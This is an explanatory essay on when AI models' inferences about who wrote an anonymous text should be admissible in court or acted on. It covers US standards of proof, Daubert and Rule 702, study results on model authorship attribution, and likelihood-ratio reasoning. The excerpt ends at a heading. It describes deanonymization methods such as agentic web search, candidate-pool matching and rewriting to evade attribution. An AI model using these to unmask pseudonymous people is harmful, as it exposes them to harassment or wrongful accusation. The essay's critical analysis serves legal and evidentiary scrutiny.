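# When AI-generated inferences about identity should be admissible in court or acted upon

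## What is an identity inference, and what can follow from one?

An identity inference is a conclusion, drawn from a text, an image or a physical trace, that a particular person wrote or did something. A fingerprint analyst makes one when telling a court that a suspect touched a window frame, and a document examiner makes one when attributing a signature. AI models can now make them too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest current models can often name the writer of a single unsigned text. The rules on what the police, an employer or a court may do with that name are mostly older than the technology, and they require very different amounts of proof for different uses.

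Suppose the manager of a delivery depot receives an unsigned email threatening to burn the building down if the company cuts the night shift. The police paste the text into a model and ask who wrote it. The model names one of the depot's dispatchers, who often posts on a trucking forum. Detectives might treat the name as an investigative lead, which is information that may direct an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest or a finding. They would read his forum posts and ask where he was when the email was sent. They might go further and arrest him, or ask a judge for a warrant to search his laptop. The company might dismiss him without waiting for the police. A prosecutor might later want a jury to hear that a model named him. The model's answer is the same in all of these uses, but the harm from a mistake ranges from a wasted afternoon for a detective to years in prison for the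 dispatcher.

### Verifying, choosing from a list, and naming anyone

The question "Who wrote this?" can refer to three tasks. In verification, the examiner has one suspect, the dispatcher, and compares the email with his known writing to decide whether he wrote both. In closed-set identification, the examiner chooses from a fixed list, such as the eleven people on the night shift. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) studies this task. It assumes that the reviewer of an anonymous scientific paper already has a few possible authors in mind, and tests whether a model can pick the right one. In open-set identification, there is no list. The system may name anyone, and the true author may be someone whose writing it has never encountered. Desai and colleagues tested models on this task without giving them candidates, web access or writing samples to compare.

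Verification is the easiest of these to check. A tester collects pairs of texts, some by the same person and some by different people, and counts how often the method wrongly reports a match and how often it misses one. For closed-set identification, a tester can count correct answers and compare them with blind guessing, which is right one time in eleven when there are eleven names. But a method that has to pick one of the eleven will do so even if the email came from an angry customer, so the result can be no more reliable than the evidence that the author is on the list.

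With open-set identification, the tester loses most of these advantages. There is no list of candidates, so nobody can say how many people the method passed over or how well their writing would have fitted. The method may also return a name when there is no good match. Desai and colleagues' prompt told the model to give its best answer even when unsure, and to attach a confidence between 0 and 1. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but it means that a name alone carries little information.

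The largest test in the study used 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The researchers could check the answers only because one of them, Hal Daumé III, had been a program co-chair of that conference. Nobody has a known answer to check against for the depot email. Any test of open-set naming has to use texts whose authors somebody already knows, which in this study meant academics, published storytellers and people with Reddit accounts. A score on those texts isn't enough to establish whether the method would work as well on writing by a dispatcher, or by whoever really sent the email.

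Once investigators have the dispatcher's name, they can turn the open task into an easier one by gathering his work emails and running an ordinary verification. This helps, but if the model chose him because his forum posts resemble the email, a second comparison that finds the same resemblance partly counts the same evidence twice. Corroboration is evidence of identity obtained independently of the model's answer, such as a record showing that the sender logged in from his phone.

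### Naming an author and naming an actor

Suppose a camera at the depot gate had also recorded a man carrying a petrol can, and face-recognition software had matched him to the dispatcher. This would be an inference about an actor, someone who did something that left a trace. If the match is correct, the dispatcher was at the gate, and the recording shows what he was doing there. An inference about an author, if correct, shows only that he wrote the words. He may not have sent them, since a colleague could have copied an old rant of his from the forum into an email. A prosecution for making threats must also prove something about his state of mind.

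An innocent person can also answer the face match more easily than the authorship match. Jurors can compare the recording with the man in the dock, although people are often poor at matching unfamiliar faces. They cannot check an authorship match by looking at him. An alibi can disprove the face match: if the dispatcher was in hospital that night, he was not at the gate. It does little to rebut the authorship match, because he could have written the email anywhere, on any day before it was sent.

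An image or a trace can identify someone without showing that they committed a crime. The person in a photograph may be a bystander, and a fingerprint on a door shows that someone touched it, but not when or why. Whatever the evidence, a conclusion about identity is only one step in an argument about guilt, and the other steps need their own support.

### Admissible and actionable

Evidence is admissible if a court may hear it, and information is actionable if someone may act on it. These are separate standards in US law, so police may be allowed to act on information that is too weak to put before a jury.

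The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what juries in federal courts may hear, mostly do not apply before trial. Rule 1101, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*, exempts grand juries, arrest and search warrants, preliminary examinations, bail decisions and sentencing. Only the rules on privilege, such as the confidentiality of what a client tells a lawyer, apply throughout. A judge deciding whether the police may search the dispatcher's laptop can therefore consider a model's answer that no jury would hear. The rules do not apply to the dispatcher's employer at all, because it is not a court.

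Evidence can also be admissible and justify very little. A receipt showing that the dispatcher bought petrol that week would probably be admitted, but it would not be enough on its own to convict anyone. Courts decide admissibility one item at a time. Whether the police may arrest or a jury may convict depends on all the evidence they have, and the law sets a series of increasingly high thresholds for such decisions.

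### How much proof each step requires

Detectives in the United States generally need no particular level of suspicion to take the least intrusive steps, such as reading a public forum or asking the dispatcher's colleagues a few questions, so a lead can start from almost anything, including an anonymous tip.

An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop him briefly in the street and question him against his will. This means the officer must be able to state specific facts that point towards a crime. An arrest requires probable cause. Under Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure (U.S. Code, 2023), a judge issues an arrest warrant if sworn statements establish probable cause to believe that an offense was committed and that the defendant committed it. A search warrant requires probable cause to believe that evidence of the crime is in the place to be searched, in this case the laptop.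 The Supreme Court has described probable cause as a "fair probability" and has declined to put a percentage on it. Lawyers generally understand that it doesn't require a better-than-even chance.

The standards that apply at trial are higher. The U.S. Supreme Court described them in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about how sure a state must be before it commits someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. In an ordinary civil suit over money, the plaintiff must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The Court explained that the two sides in such a suit should share the risk of error about equally. A judge who is 51 percent sure in each of 100 such cases, and whose confidence is accurate, will be wrong in about 49 of them. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, because society takes on almost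 all the risk of error and accepts that some guilty people will go free. The "clear and convincing" standard falls between these two. Courts use it for some accusations of fraud, for deportation and, since *Addington*, for indefinite commitment to a mental hospital.

None of these phrases has an official number. The Court conceded that there were no directly relevant empirical studies of how jurors understand the differences, and that the wording's effect on verdicts might be unknowable. It kept the distinctions anyway, reasoning that a standard of proof expresses how much a society values a person's liberty.

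Dismissal from a job does not fit on the ladder. In most US states, a private employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, unless a contract or union agreement requires more. The dispatcher could therefore lose his job on evidence too weak to justify a police stop.

### How US courts screen expert evidence

If the case reaches trial, a witness will have to tell the jury why the email points to the dispatcher, and the rules treat ordinary and expert witnesses differently. Rule 701, in the U.S. House of Representatives print of the federal rules, limits an ordinary witness to opinions that are based on the witness's own perception and need no specialized knowledge. A colleague who has read the dispatcher's emails for years might be allowed to say that the message sounds like him. An analyst who compares word frequencies is giving expert testimony, which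 the judge must screen before the jury hears it.

For much of the twentieth century, courts screened scientific evidence using the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). In that case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear the results of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure, because the technique had not yet won general acceptance in its field. Under *Frye*, the judge asks what the relevant specialists think rather than assessing the science, and some states, including New York, still use this test. It can exclude a sound new method until the field accepts it, and it can admit a poor one if its practitioners all believe in it.

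In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court gave federal judges the job of gatekeeper, with a duty to examine the reasoning themselves. The official notes to Rule 702, in the U.S. Code's *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence* (2023), set out the factors that *Daubert* suggested:

- whether anyone can test the technique, or has tested it
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
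- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how practitioners use it
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it

*Frye*'s question thus remains one of several factors, none of them decisive, and a judge may add others, such as whether the expert has dealt with the obvious alternative explanations. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. An expert on the depot email might have excellent data on how often English speakers misspell "definitely" and still have no sound basis for linking the email to the dispatcher.

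Many forensic specialists rely more on experience than on experiment, and it was at first unclear whether *Daubert* applied to them. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) settled that it does, because the judge's gatekeeping duty covers all expert testimony. Experts must be as rigorous in court as their field expects them to be outside it. The Court observed that general acceptance among practitioners does not show that testimony is reliable if the discipline itself is unreliable, as astrology is. A witness who relies on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion.

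The committee that drafted the 2000 version of Rule 702 reviewed the cases since *Daubert* and found that judges rarely rejected expert testimony. Judges can also admit only part of an expert's testimony. *Florida's New Expert Opinion Evidence Standard* (Ehrhardt, 2013) collects handwriting rulings in which federal judges in Nebraska and Massachusetts let an examiner describe similarities between two documents but not say who had written them. By contrast, a federal appeals court in the West upheld testimony that the writing on counterfeit money orders was the defendant's.

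The latest change to Rule 702, which took effect in December 2023, spells out a burden that already existed. The party offering an expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The committee added this wording because many courts had been leaving doubts about an expert's basis or application for the jury to weigh, which the committee's note calls an incorrect application of the rule. The party must show that the opinion is probably reliable, but not that it is probably correct, so a judge could admit an expert's attribution of the email to the dispatcher while privately doubting it.

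Under the same note, forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and the judge should receive an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic science for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had asked the committee for a note setting standards for such testimony. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's history, Lander learned that notes may only accompany a real amendment, and asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule so that it could add one.

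All of this assumes that a human expert testifies. The federal rules have a gap for AI output that a party offers without an expert, and in May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) was still reviewing a proposed Rule 707.

Criminal courts in England and Wales ask whether expert opinion is "sufficiently reliable to be admitted", and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Criminal Practice Directions 2023 as amended July 24* (2024) give judges a list of considerations that overlaps heavily with *Daubert*'s. Ward (2015) explains in *‘A new and more rigorous approach’ to expert evidence* that the phrase has no statutory definition because the government declined to introduce the Law Commission's draft bill, which would have defined it. Alghrani and Bennett, writing about the conviction of the nurse Lucy Letby, argue that the English system remains permissive.

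## How accurately can current models name the author of a text?

A judge applying *Daubert* will want to know how often a technique is wrong, and a detective deciding whether to visit the dispatcher should too. Most of the evidence on how well current models name the author of a single text comes from a preprint that Desai and colleagues released on December 1, 2026. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right person for 55.5 percent of 15,136 anonymous conference reviews, but its success rate varied greatly from one writer to another.

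### One text and no other help

The reviews came from 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published them, so the models cannot have memorized who wrote which. Four of the paper's authors and two doctoral students also contributed 398 private reviews of their own.

The rest of the test material is public writing: Reddit comments, short stories and novel excerpts, research papers on language technology, and reviews from journals that publish their reviewers' names. The researchers collected only texts posted after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out later, in November, but its stated knowledge cutoff is June. The researchers removed names, bylines and email addresses but kept some indirect clues, such as reviewers' references to their own papers.

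Besides the two Claude models, they tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The table shows the percentage of texts each model attributed correctly, out of those it answered. An answer for a paper counts as correct if it names any of the co-authors, but an answer for a Reddit comment must give the exact username.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
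|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Research papers (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

For the ICML reviews the researchers accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. On exact matches alone, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2 percent.

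Accuracy varies widely between models, which makes it hard to cite a general figure for "AI". Fable 5.2 was ten times as accurate as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same ICML reviews. Its Reddit score was nearly twice that of Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older. An expert witness would have to say which model produced the name, and an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

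AI writing partly explains the low scores on journal reviews. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5 percent of those, compared with 39.3 percent of the others. Someone who had a chatbot write a threat would presumably also hide much of their own style.

Counting each text equally also raises the Reddit score, because the most active users write more of the comments and are easier to name. If each account counts equally instead, Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit falls from 31 to 24 percent.

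### Familiar and unfamiliar writers

The variation is most likely due to differences in how much of each person's writing was in the model's training data. The companies do not publish those data, so as a substitute, Desai and colleagues gave a model only a name or username, asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers.

The models' ratings of how well they knew each writer predicted very well whether they could name that writer. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92 percent of the stories by people it rated as well known to it, and none of the 91 stories by people it rated as unknown. When the researchers split the scale at its midpoint, Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 40 of 71 stories by the more familiar writers and 1 of 135 by the less familiar. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 44 percent of comments from the more familiar accounts and 4 percent from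 the rest. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76 percent of ICML reviews when it gave the reviewer the top rating, and none when it gave the lowest.

Fable 5.2 also identified writers more often when they had posted more or had more reader ratings, two measures that do not involve asking the model. It named the writer of 2 percent of comments from Reddit users who had posted nothing in that community over a 12-month period, 13 percent from those with up to 50 posts and comments, and 69 percent from those with more than 500. It also named the writer of all 34 stories by people with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of 4 percent of stories by people with no profile there.

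The journalist Kelsey Piper is an extreme case of a familiar writer. According to Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, Claude named her as the author of a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Most familiar writers are much less prominent. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79 percent of the comments from a Reddit community for C++ programmers, and few of those commenters are famous outside it. The dispatcher, who posts often on a trucking forum, might be familiar to a model too.

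This could work against the dispatcher. Suppose he is innocent and the real sender has never posted in public. A model would have almost no chance of naming the sender, but it could still name the dispatcher. Fable 5.2 withheld a name on only 6.9 percent of the texts in the public and private sets, so it usually gave a wrong name for an unfamiliar author rather than no name.

The detectives also can't use familiarity to find out which situation they are in. The researchers could look up ratings for the true authors because they knew who had written each text, but the detectives don't know who wrote the email. A high rating for the dispatcher would show that the model could probably have recognized his writing, but it would not be evidence that he wrote the email.

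### Length, subject matter and effort

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words. Those groups are small, and the longer stories may have come from better-known writers, but *AuthBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern. This multilingual benchmark tests whether models can find other texts by the same author in a collection. One small model placed a correct match among its first five results 13.5 percent of the time for short documents and 54.3 percent of the time for the longest. No model scored above 18.7 percent on short documents.

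Models use more than writing style to identify an author. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80 percent of the 106 journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17 percent of the rest. To test how much subject matter alone reveals, Desai and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem. It named one of the authors for 12 percent of the papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 53 percent. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it did so for 76 percent.

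Knowing the subject helped much less for journal reviews. Opus 5.5 named 2 percent of the reviewers from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28 percent from the review itself. The subject of the depot email suggests only that the sender cares about the night shift, which the detectives could have worked out without a model.

The last influence is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. The researchers varied it on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Fable 5.2 identified about 90 percent of comments from the accounts most familiar to it at every setting. On the 19 accounts it rated slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8 percent at low effort to 44 percent at the maximum. On unfamiliar accounts, its accuracy was 8 percent at the maximum and zero at every lower setting. The scores in the table come from settings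 below the maximum, so they understate what these models can do.

### Adding web search and a pool of candidates

An investigator does not have to rely on what a model learned in training. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models, giving them web search in one set of experiments and large pools of candidates in another. The systems mostly worked from a person's collected posts, and drew more on what people had disclosed about themselves, such as jobs and interests, than on their writing style.

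Because these systems could abstain, measuring their accuracy takes two scores. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the people it could have found whom it actually found. A system that answers only when its confidence is very high will usually have high precision and low recall.

For the web-search experiment, the researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and asked an AI agent to identify the user. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the others. It therefore identified 67 percent of the users (recall), and 90 percent of the names it gave were correct (precision). Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25 to 52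 percent and precision from 72 to 90 percent.

In a separate trial, the agent tried to identify real people whose names had been withheld, 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about their use of AI. It offered 11 names. The researchers judged 9 right and 2 wrong, but they had no official answers to check against.

In the candidate-pool experiments, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They found 45.1 percent of the accounts at 99 percent precision, while an older technique adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings found 0.1 percent. At 90 percent precision, recall fell moderately as the pool grew, from 68 percent with 1,000 accounts to 55 percent with 89,000.

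Results were much poorer when people had revealed less. The researchers also studied 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community. Using only opinions about films, they tried to match each user's posts in the largest community to the same user's posts elsewhere. Recall was 2.8 percent at 99 percent precision. At 90 percent precision, recall was 3.1 percent for users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

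In all these pool experiments the right person was always somewhere in the pool. Police rarely have such a guarantee, and Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens without it:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches in which the right person is in the pool, and T is the recall. M is how often the method picks the wrong person when the right one is in the pool, and F is how often it picks anyone when the right one is absent. Suppose T is 45 percent and M and F are both 1 percent. If the right person is always in the pool, about 98 percent of the names the method gives will be correct. If the right person is in the pool in only one search in a hundred, the same method will be correct in only 31 percent of the names it gives.

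A system can be more precise if it requires more confidence before giving a name. In a further test on Reddit accounts, only one search in 10,000 had a true match. A version of the method still found at least 9 percent of the people who could be found, and 90 percent of the matches it gave were correct. So a cautious system can remain fairly precise even when true matches are rare, but it will usually find nobody.

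The researchers warn that their recall figures are probably too high for ordinary pseudonymous accounts, because people who link their profiles to their real names may not have cared about anonymity. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should change less for ordinary accounts, since a well-calibrated system should not err more often on an average profile. That is plausible for the errors M and F, but precision also depends on π, which is unknown for a trucking forum and an anonymous threat.

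### Short lists and measured style

Choosing from a short list is, in principle, easier still. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, from August 2026, gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors, including the true one. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, ranked the true author first 42 percent of the time. Twenty graduate researchers did the same task with five papers each and were right 11 percent of the time.

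The comparison with the researchers makes the model look better than it should. Random guessing among five names is right 20 percent of the time, so the researchers did worse than chance and the model did about twice as well as chance. The model's results also depended on who else was on the list. For each paper, the study added names to a shortlist, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability according to the model reached 50 percent. This shortlist included the true author 84 percent of the time when the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields. When they were experts on closely related topics, the figure fell to about 62 percent with one source of names and 51 percent with another. A list of eleven colleagues on one night shift, all worried about the same cut, would resemble these harder lists.

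An author's prominence mattered little in this study, unlike in open-set naming. The shortlist included a paper's most published author 54 percent of the time and its least published author 52 percent, possibly because a model given a list does not have to recall a name. Desai and colleagues likewise found that a list of candidate reviewers made Fable 5.2 more accurate.

In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested an agent on news articles. It combined the judgment of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, with stylometry, which attributes authorship by statistically comparing features of writing such as word frequencies. In one test, the agent had to decide whether a particular journalist had written each article, and half of the articles were by that journalist. With 500 samples of the journalist's work, it reached an F1 score of 0.827. F1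 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The model's judgment alone scored 0.681. When the agent had to tell ten journalists apart, the full method scored only 0.363.

The same agent did badly when it had to find the candidates itself. Using web search, it included the true author among its first 20 candidates for 1.2 percent of articles, and it named nobody correctly in the full test. After the researchers stocked a database with journalists and their articles, the true author was among the 20 candidates 78 percent of the time, but the agent's first choice was right for only 7.8 percent of articles. Newer models might do much better, but a good score at verification should not be quoted in support of a name that came from an open search, because accuracy on the two tasks can differ this much.

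### Writing that the tests leave out

The texts in criminal cases are often very different from reviews and news articles. The University of Graz lists blackmail letters, anonymous tips, text messages and emails among the texts that forensic linguists study. Tim Grant, a British forensic linguist, has analyzed threatening messages in stalking, murder and terrorism investigations, according to Cambridge University Press' *About the editors*. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often a current model correctly names the author of a real threat or ransom note.

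A threat can be a single sentence, much shorter than the texts Desai and colleagues tested. They used only Reddit comments of at least 200 words, from 32 communities that seemed likely to have long posts, and their shortest story had 181 words. A threat may also contain none of the technical arguments and references that help to identify an academic, and a frightened or angry person may not write the way they do on a forum.

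The sender of a threat also has a reason to disguise his writing, which a reviewer or novelist usually lacks. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author less identifiable, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 fell from 41 to 16 percent on private reviews and from 17 to 10 percent on Reddit. The rewriting protected well-known authors much less. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories by the writers most familiar to it before the rewriting and about 28 after. Neither result shows what happens when a person adds deliberate misspellings, or copies a colleague's habits so that the colleague gets the blame.

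*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested verification methods on material closer to police work: emails, text messages and social media posts. It found that GPT-4o's imitations of a person's writing did not get past them. This is useful evidence about one kind of forgery, but the study tested only verification, so it does not measure how often a model would identify the right suspect.

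Known samples of a suspect's writing may also be hard to get. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, reports accuracy of about 85 percent in choosing among ten writers of film reviews and blog posts, but notes that investigators in real cases often have little reference material. Most of the people on the depot's night shift have probably never published anything longer than a restaurant review. When Zhang and Zhang gave their agent 10 of a journalist's news articles instead of 500, its score fell from 0.827 to 0.674.

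## How much does a model's answer prove about the person it names?

Once a model has named the dispatcher, the detectives want to know how likely it is that he wrote the email. The model's overall accuracy cannot tell them, because the answer also depends on who else might have written it. Statisticians handle this by separating the strength of the evidence from everything known beforehand. They express its strength as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the named person is the source than if someone else is. The prior odds are the odds that he is the source before anyone considers the evidence in question. Bayes' theorem gives the odds afterwards, called the posterior odds:

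posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 100, one of the depot's 51 employees certainly wrote the email, and nothing else sets any of them apart. The prior odds on the dispatcher are then 1 to 50. Multiplying by 100 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 percent. If instead any of 10,000 people in the area could equally well have written the email, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and the same evidence gives a probability of about 1 percent. To reach 95 percent in that larger group, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 190,000.

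Real suspects are rarely all equally likely, and detectives can change the prior odds with new evidence. A server log showing that the email came from a computer inside the depot might narrow the suspects from 10,000 people to the 51 employees. That would raise the probability that the dispatcher wrote the email from 1 to 67 percent, even though the model's answer stayed the same.

A likelihood ratio of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times more probable if the dispatcher wrote the email than if someone else did. People often misread it as odds of 100 to 1 that he wrote it, which would be a probability of 99 percent. Lawyers and statisticians call this the prosecutor's fallacy. It ignores the prior odds, so it gives the right answer only if those odds were even. Among 10,000 possible authors, the fallacy turns a 1 percent chance into a 99 percent one. Reading the ratio as the odds of guilt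 is a further mistake, because the dispatcher could have written the words without sending them.

### Where the ratio comes from

Finding a real likelihood ratio requires testing a method on cases where the right answer is known. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of how well examiners match spent cartridge cases, gives the ratio as the share of same-source comparisons that received a particular decision, divided by the share of different-source comparisons that received the same decision. The result does not depend on how common true matches were in the test.

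For example, Desai and colleagues asked models to name the company behind each of 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds written by 34 models from 11 companies. Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" for 297 of the 299 texts by Anthropic's models, or 99.3 percent. It also gave that answer for about 290 of the other 2,243 texts, or 12.9 percent. Dividing 99.3 by 12.9 gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.7. The prior odds in the test were 299 to 2,243, so the posterior odds were almost even, and the answer "Anthropic" was right only 51 percent of the time. If Anthropic's models had written half the texts, the same ratio would have made that answer right about 88 percent of the time.

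The ratio still depends on which alternatives the test includes. Fable 5.2 never attributed a text by OpenAI's or Google's models to Anthropic. All its wrong "Anthropic" answers were for texts from the other eight companies, some of whose newest models write much like Claude. Leaving those eight companies out would have made the ratio enormous, and including more of their texts would have lowered it.

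For the depot email, the denominator is the probability that the model would name this dispatcher if someone else had written it. That probability could be fairly high if he is the only prolific forum poster who complains about night shifts at depots, and tiny if there are thousands like him. An error rate averaged over many writers does not measure this probability.

*Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* objects to building ratios from how often examiners report an "identification". It argues that analysts should first decide which ratio they need, and that this method instead fits the ratio to the data that happen to exist. It accepts that the method may be the only practical choice where features are hard to measure. The objection also applies to a chatbot's answer. If the only evidence is that the model named the dispatcher, a text full of his unusual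 habits counts for no more than one that faintly resembles his writing.

### Calibration and its cost

Most authorship software produces a similarity score, which users have to convert into a likelihood ratio. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, use weather forecasts to explain the difficulty. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days that had a 70 percent forecast. If it rains on only 60 percent of them, the forecasts overstate the chance of rain, even if rainy days still tend to get higher forecasts than dry ones. An authorship score can likewise rank pairs of texts correctly without its size measuring the strength of the evidence.

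The usual remedy is logistic regression. An analyst runs the method on many pairs of texts, some by the same author and some by different authors, and uses the results to fit a line that converts a raw score x into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

log LR = α + βx

The pairs of texts should resemble the case at hand, which is difficult for a threat because comparable texts are scarce. The analyst must decide which texts are similar enough, and opposing experts can dispute that decision. The ratio can also differ systematically depending on whether the analyst compares other people's writing with the disputed text or with the suspect's known writing.

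Barlow and her co-authors tried to avoid the need for this extra data by using a formula to correct the scores from a method called LambdaG. The raw scores can overstate the evidence when texts are long or repetitive. On 15 collections of texts, including emails, text messages and tweets, the better of their two corrections beat logistic regression in about 45 percent of tests. The result is useful when there is little comparison material, but it applies to LambdaG and not to a name that a chatbot produces.

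To compare the two approaches they used the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which penalizes a method for misleading ratios:

Cllr = ½ × [ (1/Nₛ) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRₛ) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + LR_d) ]

The first sum runs over the Nₛ test pairs by the same author, and the second over the N_d pairs by different authors. A likelihood ratio of 100 adds only 0.014 to the first sum if the authors are the same, but 6.7 to the second if they are different. A ratio of 2 for different authors is also misleading, but less so, and adds 1.6. Cllr is 0 for a perfect method and 1 for a method that always gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

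A good value between 0 and 1 is harder to define. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found no clear pattern. The best results on different datasets ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison. Users would do better to ignore a system with a value above 1.

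Analysts can split the cost into one part for failing to tell same-source from different-source pairs and another for poor calibration. This helps them see whether recalibrating would fix the problem. The formula gives equal weight to ratios that wrongly point towards a suspect and ratios that wrongly point away. Van Lierop and colleagues call this debatable in forensic work, and criminal law does not treat those errors as equal.

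### What a stated confidence is worth

A general-purpose model can attach a confidence to the name it gives. This confidence resembles a posterior probability, not a likelihood ratio, because it combines how well the writing fits that person with the model's assumptions about who is likely to have written such a text, and the user cannot separate the two.

Desai and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy across all their public texts combined. The table's figures are percentages. The last column gives the share of all of a model's answers that named the wrong person with at least 80 percent confidence.

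| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy of answers with 25%+ confidence | Share of answers with 25%+ confidence | Wrong with 80%+ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 17.5 | 27.0 | 86.6 | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 76.2 | 18.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3 | 14.8 | 52.6 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9 | 10.9 | 52.2 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 72.0 | 5.1 |

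The Claude models understated their chances of being right, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash greatly overstated its own. When their stated confidence was 25 percent or more, Fable 5.2 was right 87 percent of the time and DeepSeek was right 7 percent of the time. A detective can learn almost nothing from a model's stated confidence without knowing how well that model's confidence has matched its results.

Desai and colleagues conclude that a user can rely on the strongest model's confident answers "and be right almost every time". That claim is too strong even for the texts they tested. Of Fable 5.2's roughly 3,100 answers, about 100 named the wrong person with a confidence of 25 percent or more, and about nine of those were very confident.

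A bigger problem is that the 87 percent may not hold in a new case, because it depends on the mix of writers, much as the precision of a search depends on how often the right person is in the candidate pool. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model answers confidently on 40 percent of texts by writers it knows, and 95 percent of those answers are right. On texts by anyone else, it answers confidently 4 percent of the time, and those answers are always wrong.

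If the model is given 1,000 texts, half of them by writers it can recognize, it will answer confidently on 200 of those 500 and be right on 190. It will also give confident wrong names for 20 of the other 500, so 190 of its 220 confident answers, or 86 percent, are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 texts are by writers it can recognize, it will give 20 confident answers for those, 19 of them right, and 38 confident wrong names for the other 950. Only 19 of its 58 confident answers, or 33 percent, are then right, although its error rates for each group of writers haven't changed.

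In Desai and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 gave the writer a familiarity rating of at least 1.5 out of 3 for about 45 percent of the texts. The share is probably much lower among people who send anonymous threats to their employers, but nobody has measured it. An investigator could require higher confidence. Fable 5.2 rarely made mistakes at 80 percent confidence, which suggests that this would help. To know how much, we would need to measure how often the model is that confident about threats written by people it has never encountered.

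### When the author is not on the list

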